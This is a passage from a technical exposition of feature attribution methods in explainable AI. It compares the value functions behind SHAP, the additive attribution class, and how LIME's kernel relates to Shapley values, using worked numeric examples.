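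The equal split's violation is easy to miss because 1 and 1 are also the Shapley values. It appears only when comparing two models, as in the earlier example, where the fever's contributions rose but its equal share fell.

### One model, two games

A fixed value function is the hardest requirement to meet in practice, because most models cannot run with an input missing. Sarpong and Commey call it "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. The debate is mostly about two ways of filling in absent features. Conditional expectations average the model's output over data that agree with the present features. Independent replacement draws the absent features from the data regardless of the present features' values.

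*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum, 2020) compares the two using a model with two inputs, X_1 and X_2. The inputs are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, that always match. The model ignores X_2 and outputs f = x_1. The input to explain is x = (1, 1), for which the model predicts 1.

| Absent features filled in by | Neither present | X_1 present | X_2 present | Both present | Attributions |
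|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectations | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼, ¼ |
| Independent replacement | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½, 0 |

The rows differ only when X_2 alone is present. If X_2 is 1, then X_1 must also be 1, so the conditional expectation is 1. Under independent replacement, X_1 remains a coin toss, so the average output stays at ½.

The model never uses X_2, but X_2 is a null player only under independent replacement. Under conditional expectations it adds ½ when it comes first, as X_1 does, so by symmetry the two get equal credit. Both pairs of attributions are Shapley values and satisfy the axioms for their own game, so the axioms do not determine which game to use.

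The conditional version also violates the premise that there are enough models. For these coins, the output with X_1, X_2 or both present is f(1, 1) for every model. The models x_1, x_2 and x_1 · x_2 therefore produce the same game and get the same attributions, (¼, ¼). Symmetry and local accuracy still determine that answer, but it cannot be derived from Young's theorem because most games never arise. Independent replacement can produce every two-player game here because it also uses the model's outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

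### Which axioms hold for the model

*The Explanation Game* warns that SHAP's formulation can give substantial attributions to features the model ignores, although a user who hears that SHAP satisfies the null-player axiom will probably assume that such features get no credit. It also criticizes papers on Shapley values for concentrating on axioms and offering little justification for the games they use.

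Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, go further and consider the uniqueness result inapplicable because there are so many ways to set up the game. This is too strong, since the corrected theorem still determines the attributions within any one game. They also restate the axioms as claims about the model and check which still hold. The table compares conditional expectations and independent replacement with a single baseline input, whose values replace those of all absent features.

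| Claim about the model | Single baseline | Independent replacement | Conditional expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused feature gets 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| If the output never falls as a feature rises, neither does the feature's attribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Features with equal values and interchangeable roles get equal attributions | If their baseline values are equal | If their distribution is symmetric | If their distribution is symmetric |
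| A steeper response to a feature gives it a larger attribution | Yes | No | No |

The failure with unused features is easy to find in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditional values computed from the training data gave credit to the other seven, while the single-baseline method gave them zero. When a little noise was added to the data, the conditional method gave all ten features identical attributions. The noise made every measurement unique, so any one feature was enough to identify the patient, and every non-empty coalition had the same value.

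Conditional values can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose f = 100x + y and the inputs (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. The feature y gets an attribution of about 16 at (1, 0) but about −8 at (1, 1), although raising y raises the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in these data, so the low value of y gets credit for the large effect of x.

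Conditional values are linear as long as the list of players stays the same, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi also report that linearity fails, but their example changes the players. One model uses only y, the other uses only x, and each explanation includes only the feature used. The attributions for y are then 22.5 and 0, but y gets 13.25 in the combined model. If both features remain players throughout, y gets 11.25 in one model and 2 in the other, which add up to 13.25.

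The last row of the table matters most for SHAP because it resembles consistency. Let x take the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, independently of y, and compare √x + y with x + y. The second model responds more steeply to x throughout this range, but at x = 2 the attribution of x is about 0.03 in the first model and 0 in the second. The steeper model gives x more positive credit against a baseline of 1 and more negative credit against a baseline of 3, and these credits cancel exactly on average. Lundberg and Lee's consistency property still holds because it compares changes in f_x, which need not follow the slope of f, and here the marginal contributions of x have fallen.

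Janzing and colleagues dispute that the failure of symmetry is a fault. Suppose f = x_1 + x_2 and both features equal 2, but the average of x_1 is 1.9 and the average of x_2 is 1.5. Independent replacement attributes 0.1 to x_1 and 0.5 to x_2. The attributions differ because the game depends on the features' averages as well as on the model, which is symmetric in its inputs. Janzing and colleagues find the difference reasonable, because the value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual.

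For the single-baseline method, Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem whose axioms refer to the model itself. Shapley's four axioms do not guarantee uniqueness when features are continuous. For example, Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input, also satisfies them. For f = (x_1 + x_2)³, input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 180 to x_1 and 36 to x_2, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

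The theorem singles out the Shapley version by adding the claim in the table's second row and a requirement that attributions not depend on units, such as whether temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It takes the baseline as given, so someone still has to choose it.

"Independent replacement" does not describe a single game either. For the two equal coins and f = x_1 · x_2, drawing the absent coins together gives a base value of ½ and an attribution of ¼ to each coin. Drawing them separately gives a base value of ¼ and an attribution of ⅜ to each coin.

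### The argument for independent replacement

Janzing and colleagues defend independent replacement by distinguishing a real-world feature from the number entered into the model. Fever may be related to cough, but entering a 1 in the fever column does not change the cough column. Within the model, the inputs cause the output but do not cause one another.

To measure the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them to their values and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. Independent replacement calculates the resulting average output. The absent features keep their relationships with one another and lose only those with the present features. This argument requires no causal knowledge about patients or coins, because it concerns only what happens inside the computer.

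Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used independent replacement as an approximation that was easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent replacement is the correct definition, so better estimates of the conditional expectations make SHAP worse. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Aas and colleagues had argued the opposite, that ignoring strong correlations can produce incorrect explanations.

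Janzing and colleagues support their case with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They took w_i(x_i − E[x_i]) as the correct attribution and found that independent replacement came closer to it than conditional expectations did. But for a linear model, independent replacement calculates this same formula, apart from sampling error. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional values depart from the formula, but support for using it as the standard has to come from the causal argument.

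Independent replacement also has a drawback, because it runs the model on inputs that may never occur. The models x_1 and x_2 make identical predictions for the equal coins, yet independent replacement gives (½, 0) for the first and (0, ½) for the second. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) explains that someone can exploit this by changing a biased model only on unrealistic inputs, which can make its explanations look unbiased while its predictions on real data remain biased.

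Yeh and colleagues find that conditional values can be manipulated too, through regions where data are rare. They therefore propose axioms for the value function itself, and prove that only one function satisfies them, which depends on both the model's outputs and how common each input is. But a user then has to accept another set of axioms, and the resulting attributions lose some of the model-level properties that Sundararajan and Najmi wanted.

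### Explaining the data as well as the model

Defenders of conditional values reply that a feature the model doesn't use can still be informative about the prediction. Michiels and colleagues illustrate this with the model f = X_1 in two settings. In a court, X_1 records whether a convict has reoffended before and X_2 is race. A convict who asks whether the model uses race should see an attribution of zero for it. In a hospital, X_1 is a high heart rate, X_2 is obesity, and the output is the risk of a heart attack. A patient might want obesity to get some credit, since losing weight could lower the heart rate and so the predicted risk.

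Michiels and colleagues describe conditional values as true to both the model and the data, and they split each value into a direct part and a part due to dependence between features. In the coin example, the ¼ for X_1 is entirely direct and the ¼ for X_2 is entirely due to dependence. The convict can use the direct parts, and the patient can use the totals. The split shows where the credit comes from, but the direct parts do not reproduce the values from independent replacement, which gives X_1 ½ rather than ¼. Neither the direct parts nor the dependence parts satisfy local accuracy on their own.

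Conditional values also can't show whether losing weight would help in the hospital example. They would give obesity the same credit if a third factor caused both obesity and a high heart rate, in which case losing weight might not help. *Causal Shapley Values* replaces observing a feature with intervening on it in the world. In the coin example, this gives (¼, ¼) if X_2 causes X_1 and (½, 0) if X_1 causes X_2. Michiels and colleagues note that the causal knowledge needed to choose between them is often unavailable.

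### Changing what counts as a contribution

When all features are independent, conditional expectations and independent replacement give the same result, but it can still look wrong. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a regression tree with two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −½ when feature 2 is 0 and 1½ when it is 1.

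For the input (1, 1), feature 1 guarantees the prediction by itself, but its Shapley value is 0, while feature 2's is ¼. The average output is ¾ with neither feature present, 1 with feature 1, 1¼ with feature 2, and 1 with both. Feature 1 adds ¼ when it comes first and subtracts ¼ when it comes second, so its contributions cancel.

A single baseline can produce the same kind of result. If the outputs −½ and 1½ become 0 and 2, and the baseline is (0, 0), feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 1.

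Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley value but change the game it is applied to. In their main version, a coalition has value 1 if fixing its features guarantees an output sufficiently close to the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature to a coalition never removes this guarantee, so no marginal contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel each other out. They prove that a feature scores 0 exactly when it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. In the tree, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

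That result depends on what counts as close. Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at ½ and treat 1½ as different from 1, although a difference of exactly ½ is close enough under their printed definition. Under that definition, fixing feature 2 also guarantees the prediction, and both scores become ½.

The new scores can also be NP-hard to compute, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known, even for some classes of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed quickly. Létoffé and colleagues therefore propose sSHAP, a version that is faster to compute. It replaces the model's output with 1 if it is close to the prediction and 0 if it is not, then runs the SHAP software as usual. In a test on all 112 possible inputs of six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and sSHAP did so in none. However, sSHAP has no general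 guarantee, because contributions can still cancel.

The main version excludes misleading zeros, but its scores are not in the units of the prediction. For the patient with both symptoms, the scores are ½ and ½ because neither symptom alone guarantees an output near 2. They would be the same if either symptom alone gave an output of 50 instead of 5, since the game depends only on whether the output can change, not on how much.

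## The class of additive feature attribution methods

The theorem applies only to additive feature attribution methods. In their Definition 1, Lundberg and Lee require only that such a method's explanation g of a model f be linear in variables that are 0 or 1:

g(z') = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i z'_i

The constant φ_0 and each attribution φ_i can be any real numbers.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" lists six existing methods as members of the class. Three of them, LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), do not use Shapley values. LIME removes random sets of features, records the model's outputs and fits the explanation model g to those outputs by weighted regression. DeepLIFT takes the difference between a neural network's output for the input under study and its output for a reference input, and passes that difference back through the layers to the features.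 LRP passes the output itself back through the layers to the features.

The other three already used Shapley values:

- Shapley regression values come from retraining the model on every subset of the features and averaging the changes in the prediction that result from including a feature.
- Shapley sampling values keep the one trained model, fill in absent features from the training data, and estimate the average from a sample of coalitions.
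- Quantitative Input Influence is a broader framework for measuring how inputs affect an output, and it includes a nearly identical sampling estimate.

### What the definition excludes

Definition 1 sets no condition on how g relates to f. Suppose a random-number generator produces a constant of 3, an attribution of 7 for fever and one of −40 for cough. For the patient with both symptoms, g(1, 1) = −30, although the sickness score is 2. This g still satisfies the definition because it is a linear function of binary variables.

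Any method that gives each feature a score can also satisfy the additive definition. A saliency map assigns each feature a gradient. These gradients are not meant to be summed, but they can serve as the φ_i, with φ_0 set to 0. A method that only selects the important features also fits if φ_i is 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the rest. Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes such selections as coarse attributions.

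The definition excludes explanations that need more than one number per feature. The formula 5 · fever + 5 · cough − 8 · fever · cough reproduces all four sickness scores, but its last term multiplies two features, so the formula is not additive in this sense. The class also excludes explanations that consist of rules or of examples of similar patients.

Lundberg and Lee clearly did not mean to admit random numbers. They described an explanation model as an "interpretable approximation of the original model", and wrote that local methods are meant to keep g(z') close to f(h_x(z')) when z' is close to x'. But neither remark is part of the definition, and neither specifies how close the approximation must be.

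### Form, approximation and exact match

The claim that the methods share an explanation model could therefore mean that their output merely has the additive form, that g approximates f_x over many coalitions, or that g equals f at the input x, which is local accuracy. The table shows which of these LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP aim for.

| Method | Additive form | Approximates f_x over many coalitions | Equals f at x |
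|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | No | Yes |
| LRP | Yes | No | Yes, but some versions miss |

All three methods share only the additive form. LIME minimizes squared error over a weighted sample of coalitions, plus a complexity penalty, and its fit need not be exact at x.

DeepLIFT's attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), where r is the reference input. With φ_0 = f(r), this makes g exact for the full and empty coalitions, but DeepLIFT does not fit g to other coalitions.

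LRP has a conservation rule, under which the scores in each layer add up to the same total. Sarpong and Commey point out that the features' scores must then add up to f(x), so φ_0 is 0. Not every version of LRP follows this rule. LRP-ε divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, but the denominator also includes the neuron's bias and a small constant ε, so the shares generally do not add up to the neuron's score.

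Approximating the model well across all inputs can also conflict with matching it exactly at the input being explained. With φ_0 = 0, the Shapley explanation of the sickness score gives 0 for neither symptom, 1 for either alone and 2 for both. It is exact for neither symptom and for both, but wrong by 4 for each single symptom. An ordinary least-squares fit to the four scores gives the same attributions of 1 and 1, but with φ_0 = 2. Its outputs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, which are all wrong by 2, including the one for the patient under study, but its total squared error is 16 instead of 32.

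The largest error of any additive g is at least 2. Every additive g satisfies g(1, 1) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1) + g(0, 0) = 0, while the same sum for the sickness score is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. The absolute errors on the four inputs must therefore add up to at least 8, which is an average of at least 2.

In this example only the constants differ. With three or more features the attributions can differ as well, because the least-squares fit gives the Banzhaf values, not the Shapley values.

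### What the theorem implies for the class

If the methods share only the additive form, the theorem implies only that, for all of them, anyone who accepts the three properties, together with symmetry and the other missing premises, should use Shapley values. The same is true for saliency maps and the random-number generator. This is a reason to replace LIME's numbers with Shapley values, but it is only as strong as the reasons for accepting the properties. It does not show that LIME and DeepLIFT were estimating the same quantity.

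Lundberg and Lee went further and proposed SHAP values as a measure of importance "that various methods approximate". They connected LIME and DeepLIFT to SHAP by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. Under these assumptions, one can replace absent features with their averages, and a feature's marginal contribution is the same whichever other features are present. Even occlusion therefore gives the Shapley values if it uses those averages. Agreement between methods in this case is weak evidence that they agree on models with interactions. Covert and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, later wrote that this pair of assumptions rarely holds in practice.

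The six methods also define different games. For images, LIME replaces a missing region with an average of its neighbours, while DeepLIFT uses a reference value that the user chooses. Shapley regression values require a new model for each coalition, so the game isn't based on a single f. Even if all six methods used Shapley weights, they could still give different attributions because they remove features differently, as in the example of the two equal coins.

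The methods in this class might not all explain the same output. Lundberg and Lee took Shapley regression values from Lipovetsky and Conklin's 2001 work and described them as explaining a single prediction. Covert and colleagues instead classify Lipovetsky and Conklin's method as explaining a model's loss over a whole dataset.

Attribution methods often disagree in practice. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

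### What the common form made possible

The additive class was useful because it put every explanation in the same form, a constant plus one number per feature. Researchers could then check whether each method's numbers add up to the prediction and how they change when the model changes. Lundberg and Lee noted that users of the older Shapley methods already knew of local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but nobody had connected these properties with the other methods in the class.

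The comparison also led to new ways of estimating Shapley values. Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights so that the solution is the Shapley values. Because it estimates all the attributions together, it needs fewer runs of the model than Shapley sampling for similar accuracy. Deep SHAP keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass but uses Shapley values for the small components of the network. Max SHAP handles functions that return the largest of M inputs, and reduces the number of steps from O(M · 2^M) to O(M²).

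These estimators are good evidence that the methods have interchangeable parts. This claim is weaker than saying the original methods approximated Shapley values, and it does not require Definition 1 to exclude much.

### Other ways to unify the methods

Other researchers have looked for a more specific common feature. The table shows which of the three methods each approach covers.

| Common feature | LIME | DeepLIFT | LRP |
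|---|---|---|---|
| Additive form | Included | Included | Included |
| Removal of features | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Local function approximation | Included | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Taylor interaction effects | Left out | Included | Included |
| Functional decomposition | Included | Not listed | Not listed |

Covert and colleagues unify 26 methods that measure a feature's influence by removing features from the model. Each method is defined by three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarize the results. The 26 include LIME but not DeepLIFT or LRP. LIME's version for tabular data only partly meets the requirement of removing features. It replaces a categorical feature's value with a different one, so the output still depends on the original value, and Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature.

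The three choices are independent, so one can combine them freely. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. For a model that recognizes handwritten digits, they ranked the pixels by attribution, removed the most important first and measured the model's loss, with a higher score counting as better. They compared two explanations based on Shapley values. One set removed pixels to zero, and the other used a surrogate model trained to reproduce the original model's predictions when pixels are missing.

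| How the test removed pixels | Zero-based explanation | Surrogate-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting them to zero | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Surrogate model | 0.5 | 3.2 |

Each explanation ranked first when the test removed pixels the same way the explanation did. A common form therefore makes methods comparable but does not provide a neutral test.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat approximation as what the methods have in common. In their framework, each method chooses the g with the smallest average error over some neighbourhood of the input. Eight methods fit, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, which differ only in how they weight coalitions. DeepLIFT and LRP do not fit, because they can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, and an approximation of the function could not depend on how the network was built.

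Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Each g of the permitted kind has a largest error over all inputs, and the smallest of these errors sets a lower bound. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least this bound. For the sickness score and additive explanations, the bound is the error of 2 calculated above. It therefore makes sense to ask for the best explanation only after choosing a neighbourhood.

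The framework includes occlusion only if g is fitted to the fall in the output when a feature is removed, rather than to the output itself. With fever alone, the sickness score is 5, but the fitted value is −3. Occlusion therefore approximates a different function than LIME does.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) start from the Taylor expansion of the model around a baseline, which writes the model's output as a sum of powers and products of the inputs. They group the terms into independent effects, which involve one feature, and interaction effects, which involve several. For the sickness score, the independent effects are 5 and 5, and the interaction effect is −8. Each method corresponds to a way of allocating these effects to the features. Shapley values split the −8 equally between the two symptoms,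 while occlusion gives all of it to each.

The fourteen methods include two versions each of DeepLIFT and LRP, but not LIME. The analysis shows that DeepLIFT and Shapley values divide interactions differently. If an interaction term is proportional to x_1² · x_2, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives two thirds of it to x_1 because x_1 has the higher power, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally. However, the DeepLIFT result applies to a single step from one layer to the previous one, not to the whole network. Deng and colleagues checked seven of their fourteen formulas experimentally, but not those for DeepLIFT or LRP.

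They also propose that a method should give each independent effect to its own feature and divide each interaction effect fully among the features involved. Shapley values and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both satisfy these principles. Giving the whole −8 to the cough would also satisfy them, so they do not determine a unique method.

Deng and colleagues argue that a system covering more methods is more likely to capture what matters in them, and they count fourteen methods for their own system and six for the additive class. By that standard the additive form would rank well above theirs, since it covers every method that gives one number per feature. Their general formula is also too broad to be informative by itself. If the allocation weights can be anything, the formula can produce almost any attributions, so the informative part is the particular weights derived for each method.

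Gevaert and Saeys (2024) give feature removal a stricter mathematical form in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. They split the model into a sum of functions, one for each subset of features, and show that each way of removing features corresponds to one such split. A removal-based attribution is then a weighted sum of coalition values in the resulting game. Their framework covers LIME. It also covers methods that score groups of features, which Definition 1 leaves out. Their lists of examples do not include DeepLIFT or LRP, but these lists are not exhaustive.

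The survey by Sarpong and Commey keeps the additive form and places LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT, LRP and Integrated Gradients under it. It distinguishes them by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path from reference to input, the distribution of perturbations, and the conservation rule. These choices show how methods with the same form can answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey also write that setting every entry of z' to 1 recovers local accuracy, but this gives only φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i, which equals f(x) only if the method is locally accurate, and LIME generally is not.

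## LIME and the Shapley kernel

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to help people decide whether to trust a model. In one test, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier had judged one post by words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

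Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations that match the model's behaviour near the input, even if they fail elsewhere. LIME works in four steps:

1. Describe the input by features that can be on or off, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Switch off random sets of features and run the model on each altered input.
3. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, such as exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the width of the kernel (the weighting function).
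4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, with a penalty for complexity. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In the 2016 paper, the penalty limits the explanation to K features. The paper chooses these features approximately, using Lasso, and then calculates their coefficients with ordinary weighted least squares. The software selects features in a separate step and by default uses ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients. For images, the paper specifies Euclidean distance, whereas the software's documentation, *lime package*, gives cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors.

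| Software default | Tabular data | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is on if | Its value is in the original quartile or category | The word remains | The patch remains |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75√M | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Altered inputs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Features in the explanation | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | In effect, all |
| Penalty | Ridge | Ridge | Ridge |

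### The sickness score under LIME

Suppose LIME explains the patient with both symptoms without any penalty. It uses each of the four symptom combinations once and halves the weight for each symptom removed. The best fit is

g(z') = 32/9 − ⅓ z'_1 − ⅓ z'_2

| Symptoms present | Weight | Sickness score | LIME's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2 | 26/9 ≈ 2.89 |
| Fever only | ½ | 5 | 29/9 ≈ 3.22 |
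| Cough only | ½ | 5 | 29/9 ≈ 3.22 |
| Neither | ¼ | 0 | 32/9 ≈ 3.56 |

Local accuracy fails, because the fit at the input is 2.89 and the prediction is 2. The constant is also wrong, at 3.56 instead of the base value of 0. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an early theoretical analysis, proved that the local error of LIME's linear model, meaning the gap between its fit and the prediction at the input, is in general bounded away from zero. The LIME software returns the linear model's prediction at the input, so users can check this gap.

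### An average of marginal contributions

Consistency does not fail in this example. The weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼ multiply across the symptoms, since each removal contributes a factor of ½. If we divide them by their total, 9/4, they become the probabilities of four outcomes in which each symptom is present with probability ⅔, independently of the other. In a regression on independent features, a feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. The cough is absent with probability ⅓ and present with probability ⅔, so the fever's coefficient is

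⅓ · 5 + ⅔ · (−3) = −⅓

With M features and a factor of r for each removal, the probability is q = 1/(1 + r), and the coefficient of feature i is a sum over all coalitions S that do not contain i:

β_i = Σ_S q^|S| (1 − q)^(M − |S| − 1) · (f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S))

The weights in this sum are non-negative and add up to 1. A coefficient therefore can't fall unless one of the feature's marginal contributions falls, which makes the rule consistent. The rule is also symmetric and assigns zero to null players. Lundberg and Lee wrote that LIME's choices violate "local accuracy and/or consistency". In this setting, only local accuracy fails.

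The kernel width still matters a great deal, because it determines r.

| Factor r per removed symptom | Each coefficient | Constant | Fit at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 3.56 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | −2.27 | 6.61 | 2.07 |
| Close to 0 | −3 | 8 | 2 |

Equal weights give the Banzhaf values, and an extremely local kernel gives the same scores as occlusion. Between the two, at r = 0.6, both symptoms disappear from the explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* warns that changing one parameter can hide important features in this way. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) show a word whose coefficient changes from negative to positive as the kernel widens, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

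With three or more features, no single value of q produces the Shapley values for every game. If a model outputs 1 when two particular features are present and 0 otherwise, each has a coefficient of q, and the two add up to 1 only if q = ½. If three features must be present, each has a coefficient of q², and 3q² = 1 only if q is about 0.58. Averaging the coefficients over all values of q between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley values. For the fever, the coefficient is 5 − 8q, which averages 1.

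### What LIME estimates for tabular data

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studies LIME's default software for continuous features, whose weights also have the product form. The software divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the data. For every altered input, it draws a bin for each feature independently and then a value within that bin. A feature is on if the drawn bin contains its original value. The weight is exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of features that are off and ν is the kernel width, so each feature that is off multiplies the weight by r = exp(−1/(2ν²)).

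They proved that, without a penalty, the coefficients converge to values given by an explicit formula as the number of altered inputs grows. Rearranging the formula gives the average of marginal contributions above, where q = 1/(1 + 3r) because three of the four bins count as off. In the underlying game, a present feature takes values from its original bin, and an absent one takes values from the other three.

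The result is less local than LIME's name suggests. With ten features and the documented width, r is about 0.91 and q about 0.27, so LIME measures a feature's effect mostly on inputs where about three quarters of the other features are outside their original bins. Even an input with every feature changed has a weight of 0.41. Garreau and von Luxburg give a slightly different default width, √(0.75M), which would raise this weight to 0.51.

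Garreau and von Luxburg's formula also implies that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own. For decision trees, however, they found artifacts that could mislead users.

The bins also cause local accuracy to fail. Suppose f(x) = 2x, and the values that LIME draws from the four bins average 1, 3, 5 and 7. For any input in the top bin, the average output is 14 with the feature on and 6 with it off, so the constant is 6 and the coefficient is 8. The explanation adds up to 14 for every input in that bin, but the model predicts 13 at x = 6.5 and 15 at x = 7.5. The model is linear, so the error comes entirely from replacing x by its bin.

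### Settings that violate consistency

Text LIME lacks the product form because it does not remove words independently. Mardaoui and Garreau explain that it first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then chooses which words to remove.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if the second and third words of a three-word text are both present, and 0 otherwise. The first word has no effect, but at the default width Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives it a coefficient of about −0.175. If the model always output 0, the coefficient would be 0. LIME therefore violates consistency, which requires equal attributions because the word's marginal contributions are zero in both models.

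The number is negative because about three quarters of the total weight falls on texts with exactly one word missing. Among these, the output is 1 only when the first word is missing, so its absence appears to raise the output. Widening the kernel without limit barely changes the result, which approaches −1/6.

The image version of LIME switches each patch on or off with an independent coin toss (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*), so only the cosine kernel breaks the product form. For an image of three patches, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.0003 with zero, one, two and three patches missing, so the weight does not fall by a constant factor with each removal. In the image counterpart of the three-word example, the ignored patch gets about 0.008, a much smaller violation than in the text version.

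An infinitely wide kernel removes this violation and turns the coefficients into Banzhaf values. If a shape detector needs p patches at once, each patch gets a coefficient of 1/2^(p − 1). Garreau and Mardaoui found approximately these values when they tested LIME on a handwritten digit.

Limiting the number of features can also violate consistency, even with product weights. Suppose a model adds 5 points for fever and 3 for cough, and LIME is limited to one symptom. It selects fever and gives it 5. If the effect of cough increases to 8 points, LIME selects cough instead, and fever's attribution falls to 0 although its contributions have not changed.

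The constant in the linear model also matters. Pei (2018), in *Shapley, LIME and SHAP*, points out that the 2016 paper leaves it out. Without it, the coefficients for the sickness score with halved weights are 1.8 each instead of −⅓. If everybody's score started at 10, the coefficients would be 7.8 each, even though every marginal contribution would be unchanged. The software includes a constant, so it avoids this violation.

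A ridge penalty does not break consistency if the weights have the product form and the constant is not penalized, because it then shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. In the sickness example, a penalty of 1 shrinks the coefficient from −⅓ to −1/9. With thousands of altered inputs, the same penalty has almost no effect, and Garreau and von Luxburg saw clear shrinkage only when they increased it to 1,000.

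These results do not necessarily hold for variants of LIME, because a variant that changes the sampling, the kernel or the penalty may gain or lose consistency. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers many variants, including versions for graphs, survival models and health-risk predictions over time.

### Weights that return Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's regression and looked for settings that would make it return Shapley values. Their Theorem 2 specifies squared error, no complexity penalty, and the following weight for a coalition z' with |z'| features present:

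π(z') = (M − 1) / ((M choose |z'|) · |z'| · (M − |z'|))

Here (M choose |z'|) is the number of coalitions of size |z'|. The printed error term has a small mistake. It applies the inverse of h_x to z' instead of h_x itself, which maps coalitions to model inputs.

| Features in the model | None present | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 2 | ∞ | 1/2 | ∞ | | |
| M = 3 | ∞ | 1/3 | 1/3 | ∞ | |
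| M = 4 | ∞ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | ∞ |

The weights are infinite for the empty and full coalitions because the denominator is zero. They force an exact fit for both, which fixes the constant at the base value and imposes local accuracy. A program can avoid infinite numbers by using these two constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns.

For the sickness score, the constant must be 0 and the attributions must add up to 2. The regression then minimizes (5 − φ_fever)² + (5 − φ_cough)² subject to these constraints, which gives φ_fever = φ_cough = 1.

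With more features, the constraints fix the total, and the finite weights determine the differences between attributions. At the minimum, φ_i − φ_j is a weighted average of

f_x(T ∪ {i}) − f_x(T ∪ {j})

over all coalitions T that contain neither feature. Each T counts in proportion to the kernel's weight for coalitions of size |T| + 1. The difference between two Shapley values is an average of the same quantities, in which every size of T has the same total weight. Because there are (M − 2 choose |T|) coalitions T of a given size, each must have a weight proportional to 1/(M − 2 choose |T|). The Shapley kernel satisfies this condition, since its formula simplifies to

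π(z') = 1 / (M · (M − 2 choose |z'| − 1))

Pintér's three-symptom game shows the calculation. The score is 0 for any symptom alone, 3 for fever and cough, 1 for fever and headache, 2 for cough and headache, and 3 for all three. Replacing cough with fever changes the score by 0 if headache is absent and by 1 − 2 = −1 if it is present. The average is −½, so fever gets ½ less than cough. Replacing headache with cough changes the score by 0 without fever and by 3 − 1 = 2 with it. The average is 1, so cough gets 1 more than headache. The only attributions with these differences and a total of 3 are 1 for fever, 1½ for cough and ½ for headache, which are the Shapley values.

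### Why the finite weights matter too

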